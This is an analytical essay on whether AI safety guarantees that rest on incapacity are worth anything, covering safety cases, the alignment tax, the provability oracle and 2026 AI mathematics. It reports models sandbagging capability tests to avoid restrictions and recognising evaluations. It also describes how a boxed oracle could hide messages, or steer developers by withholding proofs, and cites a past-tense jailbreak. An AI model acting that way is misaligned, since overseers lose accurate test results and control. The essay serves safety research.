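# Whether an AI safety guarantee that excludes capability is worth anything

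## What safety guarantees, capability and usefulness are

An AI safety guarantee is a claim, proved or bounded under stated assumptions, that an AI system will not cause a specified kind of harm. Other branches of engineering have long used such claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. Nobody has a comparable theory of modern AI. Guarantees are easiest to obtain for systems that can do very little, and a long-running objection is that these guarantees are worthless because whatever makes the system safe also makes it useless. The objection is usually aimed at an imagined superhuman AI whose only output is a single verified bit indicating that a given theorem has a proof.

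Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights using examples, called training data, and the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Someone can also supply information in the model's input when using it, such as a contract pasted into a chat window. This is called in-context information. The claim that a system "does not know" something is therefore ambiguous, because a model with no trace of a company's accounts in its weights can still answer questions about them once someone pastes them in.

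### The parts of a safety guarantee

One of the easier guarantees to aim for, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that prints DNA to order, provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee has four parts. The harm excluded is the printing of any sequence on a particular list. The situations covered are all possible orders, including those meant to fool the machine. The assumptions are that the machine runs the software that someone checked and that nobody has rewired it. The strength is that of a proof, which leaves no chance of failure as long as the assumptions hold. The guarantee does not cover pathogens missing from the list or customers who go to a less careful manufacturer.

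Developers of large AI systems can set out the same parts in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) advises them to start by replacing the vague promise of no catastrophe with specific outcomes to exclude, such as the model's weights leaving the company's server. The developers then specify the setting and period of deployment and defend their assumptions about the deployment, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the weights, or that firms permitted to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service. The paper gives 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the deployment period and recommends lower figures for worse outcomes.

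Safety guarantees vary greatly in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of checking a system on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and standardised testing is level 2. The middle levels use automated tools that search for inputs on which the system fails, and some of these tools can inspect its internal states. At level 8, the tester can also state how much of the space of possible situations remains unexamined. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which is a full proof when the bound is zero. Level 10 adds that the proof is short enough for a person to read and check. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

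A test result can support a bound on probability, but only with further assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles with no intervention from its test driver, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That "probably" is rather weak, because if failures arrive independently and at a constant rate, a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a chance of e⁻¹, about 37 percent, of completing the trial without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, one can claim only that the car fails less than about three times per million miles, since e⁻³ is roughly 5 percent. The inference also assumes that future road conditions resemble those of the trial. Human drivers may grow more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, in which case the trial would no longer support the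 bound.

Proofs also depend on assumptions. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. A proof about a system's effects on the outside world holds only relative to a mathematical model of that world.

### Capability, knowledge, agency and usefulness

A capability is something a system can do when someone directs it to, whether or not anyone wants it done. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines this formally for AI models. The definition uses a range of questions q, a range of prompts p for asking them, and a score m for the model's behaviour. The model M has the capability if its average score, E[m(M; q, p)], stays clearly above a baseline τ and small rewordings do not change the result. This excludes lucky hits. The definition also allows for capabilities that nobody has noticed. The right prompt, or direct steering of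 the model, will bring out a latent capability, whereas an absent one requires further training.

Knowledge is the information a system holds in its weights or context. Agency is the pursuit of goals through a series of actions with little supervision. Usefulness is the value of what a system does for someone, compared with what they would have had without it.

Knowledge, capability, usefulness and agency are distinct, and most of them are easy to find without the other three. An encyclopaedia in a script that nobody can read any more contains knowledge, but it has no capabilities or goals and is no use to anyone. A pocket calculator can multiply, but it has no knowledge of the world and no goals, and it is useless to someone whose phone already multiplies. A blanket is useful on a cold night but has no knowledge, capability or agency. Agency is harder to find on its own, and the nearest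 example is perhaps a toy program that searches for a route across a grid of nine squares. It compares plans against a goal, but its world contains nothing to know and nothing worth doing.

Whether the toy program has agency depends on how agency is defined, which is disputed. *AGI safety from first principles* discusses a definition from Hubinger and colleagues, under which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The route-finder meets this definition, but it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also puts human planners in the same class as gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training.

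Researchers measure something close to usefulness in uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The same comparison works for harm. A chatbot that recites what any textbook contains gives very little help to someone who has the textbook, whether that person is a student or a would-be poisoner.

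Capability scores are a poor substitute for this kind of comparison because good results on standard tests do not reliably predict performance in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that had scored well on tests still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### Safety by incapacity and safety by disposition

A toddler will not embezzle from a bank because it can't, which is safety by incapacity. An honest accountant has the ability to embezzle but does not, which is safety by disposition. In AI systems, this disposition is usually called alignment, meaning a tendency to use one's capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

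Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for an argument that a system is safe because it is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome. The argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if someone ran the system on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team, whose members play the attacker, first lists the ways the system or its users could cause the outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies. Finally, the developer trains the system on those tasks to rule out latent capabilities, for example with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. The list is the weak step because attackers may think of something the red team missed, in particular new software that wraps around the model and extends what it can do.

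An argument from disposition starts with evidence that the system has behaved well in many tested circumstances, for example by always following the developer's rules. The developer must then argue that it will keep doing so in untested circumstances, including on rare inputs. The system may also behave well only while it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower on capability tests after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions. The second finding is also a problem for inability arguments, which depend on a failed test showing that the model lacks the capability.

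Developers can also rely on a system's surroundings to make it unable to do harm. The system could do the harm if it were unrestricted, but monitoring or restricted access stops it. Clymer and colleagues call this control. It fits the analysis by Bengio and colleagues, in which humans lose control of AI only when it has sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity.

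Some people would reserve the word "safe" for an AI's disposition. A one-line statement of this view appears alongside *Safe but useless*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment: a really safe agent "has the capacity to do anything, but chooses to do what the programmer wants". The reason is clearer from the standard in Arbital's *Advanced safety*, that a proposal should succeed, or fail safely, even if the AI becomes much smarter than its developers. A guarantee based on incapacity tends to stop holding at that point. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases will probably rest on inability, the relatively well-established kind of argument, but systems will eventually cross the thresholds of dangerous capability if progress continues. There were signs of this in 2025, when several companies released models with additional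 safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. As of 2024, developers had no well-established methods for supporting the alternatives, arguments from control or disposition, and no real-world stress tests of them.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance, money or time lost by making an AI system safe. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe version performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. The tax is at its maximum when making the system safe removes all of its performance, which leaves a choice between an unsafe system and no benefit from AI. The entry expects the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

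If making a model safe reduces only its performance, the tax is a simple fraction. A model that solves 80 problems out of 100 before its developer makes it safe, and 72 afterwards, has lost 8 of its 80, a tax of 10 percent. The tax depends on which problems are tested. A model that loses only its knowledge of viruses is as useful as before to a novelist but nearly useless to a virologist. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by favouring methods that are easier to align or making existing methods easier to align.

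### Four systems compared

Yudkowsky's ideal model of a safe and useless agent is a rock. Physics lets anyone guarantee, without tests, that a rock will never write malware or deceive its owner, though the guarantee does not cover a person who throws the rock. A system is trivially safe if it meets a safety requirement only because it does nothing, or nothing that matters, and the rock is the standard example. It also has no alignment tax, because there was never a more capable rock to make safe.

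An untrained neural network with random weights, as large as a leading language model, needs the same chips and electricity but produces noise. One can calculate a safety guarantee for it. If it picks each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), the chance that it produces one particular passage of 100 tokens is 100,000⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ such passages would serve as dangerous instructions, the chance of producing any of them in one attempt is at most 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

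That bound covers only harms that take skill. If someone wires the network to a valve in a chemical plant so that half of its tokens open the valve, it will open the valve about half the time. The bound also assumes that the weights stay as they are. Training can supply the dangerous capabilities the network lacks, so anyone with enough data and money could void the guarantee. Until someone trains it, the network is good for very little except as a starting point for training or a source of random text.

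A theorem checker is a program that takes a formal statement and a proposed proof and confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The guarantee is that it never accepts an invalid proof. People can establish this because the program is only a few hundred lines of human-written code, by Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate. The guarantee assumes that the code is correct and that the hardware runs it faithfully. It doesn't cover whether the axioms are true or whether the formal statement correctly translates the theorem that somebody wanted. The checker has no model of the world and no goals, but it has a use that the rock lacks. Checking a proof takes almost no ingenuity, even when finding it took a great deal, so the checker lets people rely on proofs from a source they don't trust. It has no use without a supply of proofs, and its value to people outside mathematics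 depends on what they can do with proved theorems.

A current language model can have the same architecture as the random network and differ only in its weights. It can write working code and answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics, and Bengio and colleagues put the users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more each week. They also report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output through billions of weights. Safety training does not reliably carry over to unusual inputs, and rewriting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found a way past its precautions within a day. For the model itself,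 a developer can offer mostly a record of tests, which covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Stronger guarantees are more realistic for the equipment around the model, such as a computer that provably refuses a login without the right credentials, or a chip with a remote switch that provably shuts it down.

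## The objection that a safe system may be useless

One objection to proposals for safe AI is that a safety measure works only when developers apply it so strictly that the AI can no longer do anything worthwhile. Arbital explains this objection with a comparison to scissors. Scissors that can cut paper can also cut skin, and wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them harmless but unable to cut paper. Safety scissors just sharp enough for paper can still hurt someone who tries hard enough. Scissors in foam might cut clay, but anyone who defends them on that ground has to name something very useful that people can do by cutting clay.

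A rock is the extreme case of a system that gives up capability for safety, and theorists can use it to check their definitions of safety. If a definition gives its highest score to a rock, a developer who optimises for that score alone may end up with a costly but useless system, such as a chatbot that refuses every request. The definition needs to be paired with a measure of what the system achieves.

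### The provability oracle

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The provability oracle, the imagined AI with one verified bit of output, is about as restricted as an oracle can get. Its proofs have to start from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a short list of assumptions about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. With the details of the verifier that Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* adds, the scheme has four steps:

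1. People write the theorem in a formal language and pass it to the AI, which runs in a shielded box with no other connection to the outside.
2. The AI looks for a proof and hands any proof it finds to a verifier, which is a theorem checker in an isolated part of the computer. The AI does not know the verifier's exact code, which makes a bug in it harder to exploit.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and discards the text.
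4. The bit leaves the box at a fixed time.

These restrictions block ways for the AI to influence people. The verifier discards the proof because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could perhaps hide a message in such a long text or write it to mislead readers. The answer comes at a fixed time because its timing would otherwise carry information too. If the AI could answer at any second within an hour, its choice of second would carry log₂ 3,600, or almost 12 bits, on top of the answer.

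People can very likely trust a 1, even from a hostile AI, as long as the verifier has no exploitable bug and the shielding works. They can learn much less from a 0, because the theorem may have no proof, the AI may have failed to find one, or the AI may have found one and withheld it.

The loss of a trustworthy "no" is considerable. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, a discussion on LessWrong, explains what people could do with an oracle that truthfully says whether a statement can be proved in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. They could ask it whether the axioms prove that a given computer program eventually halts. If the program does halt, a proof exists that simply lists its steps, so a truthful "no" means that the program runs forever. If the program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts only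 when it finds one, a truthful "no" would establish Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that there is no such number. The same "no" from an AI that may be withholding proofs establishes nothing. People could ask instead for a proof that the program never halts, but the axioms may not be enough to prove it, and the AI could withhold a proof if there is one.

An AI that can only withhold proofs still has some influence. Suppose its developers are choosing between two designs for their next AI and ask for a similar theorem about each. The AI can prove both but proves only the one about the design it prefers, and the developers build that design, even though every claim of provability they received was correct. Over 1,000 questions with provable answers, the AI can choose 1,000 bits by deciding which proofs to withhold, enough to store 125 characters of ordinary text. The guarantee rules out false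 claims of provability, but it only limits how much the AI can steer its developers.

### One measure or every system

Arbital first words the objection as "This type of safety implies uselessness", then adds that, "conversely", any AI powerful enough to be useful will still be unsafe. In logic, the converse of "if A, then B" is "if B, then A", and the contrapositive is "if not B, then not A". Suppose both wordings are about all AI systems, and let S(x) mean "x is safe" and U(x) mean "x is useful". The first wording is then S(x) → ¬U(x) for every x. Its converse, ¬U(x) → S(x), would mean that every useless system is safe, which is false because an untrained network controlling a valve in a chemical plant is useless and dangerous.

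The claim that safe systems are useless is equivalent to its contrapositive, that useful systems are unsafe. Either way, the claim is that no system is both safe and useful. A single safe and useful system would refute it. To establish it, someone would have to show that every possible way of making useful AI safe fails.

Critics usually aim the objection at one safety measure, as the words "this type of safety" suggest. They claim only that whenever this measure makes an AI safe, it also makes it useless, which is weaker and much easier to support than the claim that every safe AI is useless. Foam rubber may ruin every pair of scissors, but a locked drawer keeps them away from children and leaves them sharp. Likewise, an argument that a one-bit output ruins an AI doesn't apply to a developer who instead monitors the system or leaves certain knowledge out of its training data.

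### The argument in premises

Against a single measure, the argument runs as follows:

1. The measure makes the AI safe only when developers enforce it fully.
2. Full enforcement removes every valuable use of the AI.
3. A measure that leaves no valuable use solves nothing.
4. Therefore, the measure solves nothing.

Restrictions on ordinary tools probably do not need full enforcement. Blunt school scissors cause fewer and milder injuries than sharp ones, and schools accept the remaining risk. Partial enforcement is less reassuring against a superintelligence looking for a way out, which might need only one gap. The need for full enforcement therefore depends on how capable the system is and whether it works against the restriction.

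The provability oracle shows how quickly the danger can return. Suppose its users want the proof as well as the bit. They can ask whether the theorem has a proof of at most a million bits that begins with 0 and, if the answer is not a 1, whether it has one that begins with 1. They can find each later bit the same way. If such a proof exists and the AI cooperates, they will have all of it after at most two million questions, without changing the box or the verifier. But most theorems have many proofs, and the AI can choose which one the users read by withholding a 1 at the right moments. The users therefore regain a useful written proof, but also the risk that led the designers to discard written proofs.

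The premise that full enforcement removes every valuable use covers even uses nobody has thought of. Arbital's evidence is that nobody knows how to do enough good with the oracle. That is a good reason for a developer not to rely entirely on the oracle, but it doesn't show that no valuable use exists. A single valuable use would refute the premise, and candidates include proofs that a piece of software has no security flaws.

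A safety measure can also be worthwhile when it leaves a system with no valuable use. A system might yield a benefit of 100 in 99 cases out of 100 and a loss of 20,000 in the remaining case. Its average value would be 99 − 200 = −101, so making it useless would raise that value to 0, an improvement of 101. The improvement is real only if someone would otherwise have run the system and nobody else runs a similar one in its place.

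The argument also works only if "valuable" means the same thing throughout. If any benefit counts, the oracle has valuable uses, because it can settle mathematical questions that people care about. If only helping to prevent an AI catastrophe counts, the oracle may well have no valuable use, but then the argument shows only that it does not help to prevent a catastrophe, and people could still want it for mathematics.

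### How useful a safe system has to be

People who call a safe system useless may have any of three standards in mind. The lowest is positive value, which a system meets if someone is better off with it than without it. The strategic standard is more demanding, and a system meets it only by doing enough to change how dangerous AI turns out to be. The competitive standard requires the safe system to be nearly as effective as the unsafe alternative. A safe system that costs ten times as much to run would usually fail this standard, even if it did everything its buyers wanted.

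A system can meet the strategic standard and fail the competitive one, or the reverse. A slow, expensive system that did nothing but find a reliable way to inspect other AIs might greatly affect the danger from AI, while a safe music recommender might match its rivals without affecting that danger at all.

The provability oracle meets the standard of positive value. It fails the competitive standard, because the same AI without the restrictions could give the same answer and also explain the proof. On Arbital's account it also fails the strategic standard, and *Safe but useless* calls it useless in this sense. *Relevant limited AI* observes that nobody has stated a plan for saving the world that lacks only a superhuman ability to detect which theorems are provable. It also rejects the reply that humanity should build only provability oracles, because people cannot coordinate well enough to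 keep to one kind of AI indefinitely, and an oracle has no obvious use that would stop someone from building another kind.

*Relevant limited AI* treats finding a better candidate task as an open problem. The task would have to make great progress on what Arbital calls the value achievement dilemma, roughly the problem of getting through the development of advanced AI without a catastrophe. It would also have to be something that a limited AI of one of three kinds could do.

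One kind of AI has a goal that is exceptionally easy to specify. If the programmers can state exactly what counts as success, the AI is less likely to satisfy their wording in an extreme or unforeseen way that they would hate. It also needs a trustworthy method for limiting side effects, because it could still do damage while pursuing an exactly specified goal.

Another kind of agent uses a known algorithm and does not improve itself, so its developers don't have to make sure that its goals would survive changes to its own code. They would still need a trustworthy way to build it and an important task that it could do without improving itself.

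The remaining kind has few enough options for people to survey them all, yet those options include an answer that people could trust and could not have found themselves. The provability oracle may have few enough options, and it gives answers that people can trust and might never have found. But it lacks a theorem whose provability would resolve the larger dilemma.

### AI mathematics in 2026

Arbital claimed in 2016 that nobody knows how to do enough good with proofs. By 2026, AI systems were producing proofs in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. Each result took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release contained 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed to the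 model. That is a success rate of about 9 percent, counting problems for which OpenAI claims only a partial solution.

Many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, much as the oracle's verifier would. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counted checkable proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 percent. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 percent a few days after the release, and OpenAI had said it would keep adding proofs.

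OpenAI's model wrote whole papers for people to read, one of them 199 pages long, so it is not a provability oracle. The release is still evidence about how useful such an oracle would be, because a verified bit can hardly be more useful alone than with its proof attached. If the full papers turn out to have little practical value, single bits about the same theorems would have even less.

The 199-page paper is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, and nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom Zvi (2026) quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*, wrote that a human who did this would get an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

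Part of this value would remain even if the answer were only a single bit. Many theorems have the form "if the zeta function has no zeros in this region, then ...", and mathematicians can drop the "if" once they can trust that the condition holds. The practical gain is small. Leech and colleagues rate the result's practicality as "none", because it offers a way to remove randomness from some algorithms whose random versions are already fast.

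Other results are worth little without the proof. The model showed that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. For n = 10,000, the old bound is larger by a factor of n^0.12, or about 3. This ignores constant factors, which can easily cancel the gain, and Zvi reports that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. If someone does, programmers will need the method itself, but a provability oracle would confirm only that the bound is provable.

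The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* he argues that dismissing them for that reason misses how mathematics comes to matter (Aaronson, 2026). He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 cases would find new things to do with them, some of practical value. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the release, but it does not help the case for the provability oracle, whose output contains no ideas.

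Other mathematicians doubt that even full papers bring enough understanding. More than 8,000 of them have signed an open letter by 28 Fields medallists, which warned after an earlier OpenAI result that AI companies risk closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) quotes a mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who wrote *Slopocalypse*, regards solved problems as only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters. If he is right, a machine that settled every open problem with a bare 1 would increase the number of solved problems without adding to what matters.

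The oracle also answers only the questions people ask it. Much of the work in research is finding the right theorem to prove. The mathematician Terence Tao distinguished solving open problems from building theory in a July 2026 lecture. Marcus discusses the lecture in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* and sees no evidence so far that OpenAI's model can build theory.

Still, some specialists care about the answers themselves. After OpenAI released ten earlier results in the summer of 2026, the quantum-computing researcher Henry Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he felt the importance of these questions in his bones. He had worked on one of the problems for a couple of years as a graduate student. A trustworthy 1 would be worth having for someone in his position, though it would probably be a disappointing substitute for the proof.

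A single bit is most useful when people already have a proof and want to know whether it is right. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Corrections followed, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a formally verified version existed by 10 November 2026. In such a case the ideas are already in print, and the bit adds confirmation that the proof is right. Until recently, people had to do most of the tedious work of translating proofs into checkable code. A group of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and in November the company said the same job now took 30 hours.

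The October release also shows how reliable such a bit is. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Zvi notes that none of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Users of a checked proof also don't have to trust the company's account of how it was made, because a Lean proof is equally valid however many agents worked on it. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises people to treat claims that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

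The checker confirms the formal statement, which may differ from what people think they have proved. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the team found the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution, so the harm may be slight. But people who knew only that the checker had returned a 1 could not have noticed the mismatch. The zeta result is easier to trust because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so an expert can read it and see what the model proved.

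The release is limited evidence about proof-only systems because OpenAI posed well-known open problems. Someone who wanted practical benefits would ask about other things, such as whether a fast method for factoring large numbers exists, since widely used encryption depends on there being none. If the system returned a verified 1, banks and governments would know to change their encryption. Attackers would not get the method, though they would have more reason to look for it. That one bit would bring a large benefit, but it would not make advanced AI any less dangerous.

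Arbital's verdict has held up so far on the strategic standard. Aaronson is enthusiastic about the results but treats pacing AI progress and working out alignment as separate and much more consequential tasks. The proofs came from a general model that OpenAI is working to release, and the model's success gives other developers little reason to settle for a machine that can only prove theorems.

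## Can a system that knows nothing about the world have economic value?

World-independent data is training data that would be the same whatever our world were like. Pure mathematics qualifies, as does the output of random computer programs, and some researchers propose training on an entire invented world. A system that learns only from such data has no facts in its weights about our chemistry, markets or people. Many harms would be very hard for it to cause, but critics say it would also be worthless:

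1. Paid work depends on facts about our world.
2. A system trained only on world-independent data has no such facts.
3. Therefore, it cannot do paid work.
4. Therefore, a safety guarantee about it is worth nothing.

Ordinary software can have economic value without containing any facts about the world. A spreadsheet program contains no facts about the firm that buys it, but firms pay for it because their staff enter the facts and the program does the arithmetic. The critics are right, however, about a system that never receives any facts, and probability theory gives the exact limit on what such a system can do.

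### The limit for a system that receives no facts

Let W be the state of the world, meaning everything that affects the outcome and could have been otherwise. Let A be the action the system takes, and let u(a, W) be the payoff from action a in state W. If no information about W reaches the system, either in training or in use, then A is independent of W. Someone who saw only the system's action would learn nothing about the world from it. The system may still choose at random, taking each action a with probability P(A = a). Its expected payoff is

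E[u(A, W)] = Σₐ P(A = a) · E[u(a, W)] ≤ maxₐ E[u(a, W)].

The equality relies on the system's action being independent of W. Otherwise, the system might favour an action in the states where that action has a high payoff, and the average payoff E[u(a, W)] would understate how well the system does. The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. The system therefore does no better on average than the best fixed action, which is the one a person would choose if they had to commit before learning anything about W.

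Suppose exactly one of four compounds cures a disease, all four are equally likely to be the one, and choosing it is worth 100. Any choice, fixed or random, has an expected payoff of 25. A superintelligence that thought about the problem for a century would also expect 25, because it has no information that favors one compound over another.

The limit of 25 is above zero, but the system is useless here because anyone can pick one of the four compounds and expect 25 without it. If one compound had a 70 percent chance of being the cure, the best fixed action would be worth 70. But the system could reliably choose that compound only if its designers knew the odds and built them in, and those odds are a fact about our world.

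Developers can break the independence by accident. Suppose a developer trains four systems, each of which always recommends a different compound, and keeps the one whose patients recover. That system will earn 100 every time, even though its training data contained no chemistry, because the developer's selection supplied the missing fact. Choosing one of N systems can pass on at most log₂ N bits of information, which here is 2 bits, enough to identify the right compound.

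### Facts supplied when the system is used

The critics' argument treats a system with no facts in its weights as if its actions had to be independent of the world. That doesn't follow, because people can put facts in its input. Let X be the input. The system can now choose a different action for each input, so the limit on its expected payoff becomes

E[maxₐ E[u(a, W) | X]].

Suppose a laboratory has run an assay, a test of how each compound acts on diseased cells, and the readings are enough to calculate which compound is the cure. The system has never learned any pharmacology, so its input includes both the readings and an explanation of how they relate to a cure. A system that can do the calculation earns the full 100. If the readings are noisy and the compound they indicate is right only 70 percent of the time, the system can earn at most 70.

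Whether the system is useful depends on how hard the calculation is. If a chemist could do it in five minutes, the system adds very little. If the calculation would take a thousand years by hand, a chemist who has the readings still has to guess and expects 25, so the system adds 75.

The chemist is paying the system for computation. In the technical sense, the system adds no information, because whatever its answer reveals about the cure was already in the readings. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, I(A; W) ≤ I(X; W), where A is the system's answer, X is its input, W is the world, and I measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds whenever facts about W reach the system only through X.

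It may seem odd that a calculation can be worth so much when it adds no information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes the puzzle partly to the assumption, in standard theories of information, that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, which measures the structure that someone with limited computing power can learn from data and excludes noise they could never predict.

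*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed no facts about our world beyond the rules and the position on the board. The training program is short, and anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the best move by brute force. The trained network is far larger because it stores what AlphaZero learned over a great many games. A player with an ordinary computer would get good moves from the network but nothing useful from the short program.

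A theorem prover likewise needs only axioms and a statement to prove, so even the provability oracle has some value. Scheduling is worth more money. Suppose a factory has to put 20 jobs through one machine, and the manager supplies each job's length, deadline and penalty for finishing late. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders. A computer that checked a billion orders per second would need about 77 years to try them all. A solver that finds the cheapest order by a faster method can save the factory money without any information about what the factory makes.

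The solver depends on the manager to mention everything relevant. If one job leaves wet paint in the machine and nobody writes that down, the solver may schedule a job that needs a clean machine straight after it. Someone who had worked in a factory would probably have asked about this. Writing facts down also costs money. If a better schedule saves 1,000 dollars a week but preparing the input takes 1,200 dollars of staff time, the system isn't worth using.

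### The same limit applied to harm

The inequality also applies to harm. Let h(a, W) be the harm that action a does in state W. If the system receives no information about W, its expected harm is at most maxₐ E[h(a, W)], the expected harm of the worst fixed action. Suppose a bank picks a random six-digit code for its vault. A hostile superintelligence with no information about the code has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the vault on the first attempt. Its ignorance would give similar protection to an official it might blackmail or a program with a flaw it might exploit.

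Ignorance gives much less protection against actions that are harmful in most worlds. Deleting every file within reach would do damage in almost any world where people keep things on computers, and a system can do this without knowing what the files contain or who owns them. The inequality doesn't exclude this because the expected harm of that fixed action is already high. Developers who rely on ignorance therefore also have to restrict what the system can do, for example by giving it no access to anyone's files.

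Facts in a system's input raise the limits on both the benefit and the harm it can produce, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose one of four compounds cures a disease and another kills the patient. With no data, a system that aims to cure has a 1/4 chance of picking the right compound, and so does a system that aims to kill. An assay that identifies only the cure raises the first chance to 1 but the second only to 1/3, since the lethal compound must be one of the other three. If the assay also identifies the lethal compound, both chances rise to 1.

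People can make a system safer by choosing what to tell it, but this works poorly when the same fact can be used for good or harm. For example, a programmer needs a description of a security flaw to repair it, and an attacker could use the same description to break in.

Users may also give the system more information than they intend. A long report about four compounds contains a good deal of English and some evidence about the people who wrote it. A system that is better at learning from its input could learn more from such a report, and recent experiments suggest that even a system with no training on real data can learn quite a lot from its input.

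### Models trained without real data

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion bytes of data containing no human language. Each training sequence came from a new, randomly generated system of 8 to 32 connected nodes. At each step, the nodes updated their values according to random rules and the system output one byte. The model had to predict the next byte. It never saw the same system twice, so it could do well only by inferring the rules from the earlier bytes in the sequence.

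They then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in six languages. Its predictions were scored in bits per byte, where lower is better and guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes scores 8. After a million bytes of text, the model scored between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. At those scores, it typically gave the correct byte a probability of about 54 and 19 percent respectively (2⁻ᵇ for a score of b). Scores are hard to compare across languages because a Latin letter usually takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

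A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, or two or three novels. A guarantee that a system knows nothing about human language would therefore weaken as soon as someone gave it a few books. But predicting the next byte is far from understanding the books, and the model predicts less accurately than language models trained on trillions of tokens.

The same weights also compressed other kinds of data better than standard compression methods. On source code the model needed 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for the best of the three methods tested. The margin was smallest on DNA, at 1.94 against 1.99. The model could not compress the binary digits of π, and still needed one bit per digit after a million digits. A short program can compute π, but there is no way to tell which program from the digits alone. The model was also unreliable at comparing numbers. After Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich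 gave it 8,192 worked examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97 percent of the time if one was half the other, but only 68 percent of the time if they differed by a fifteenth.

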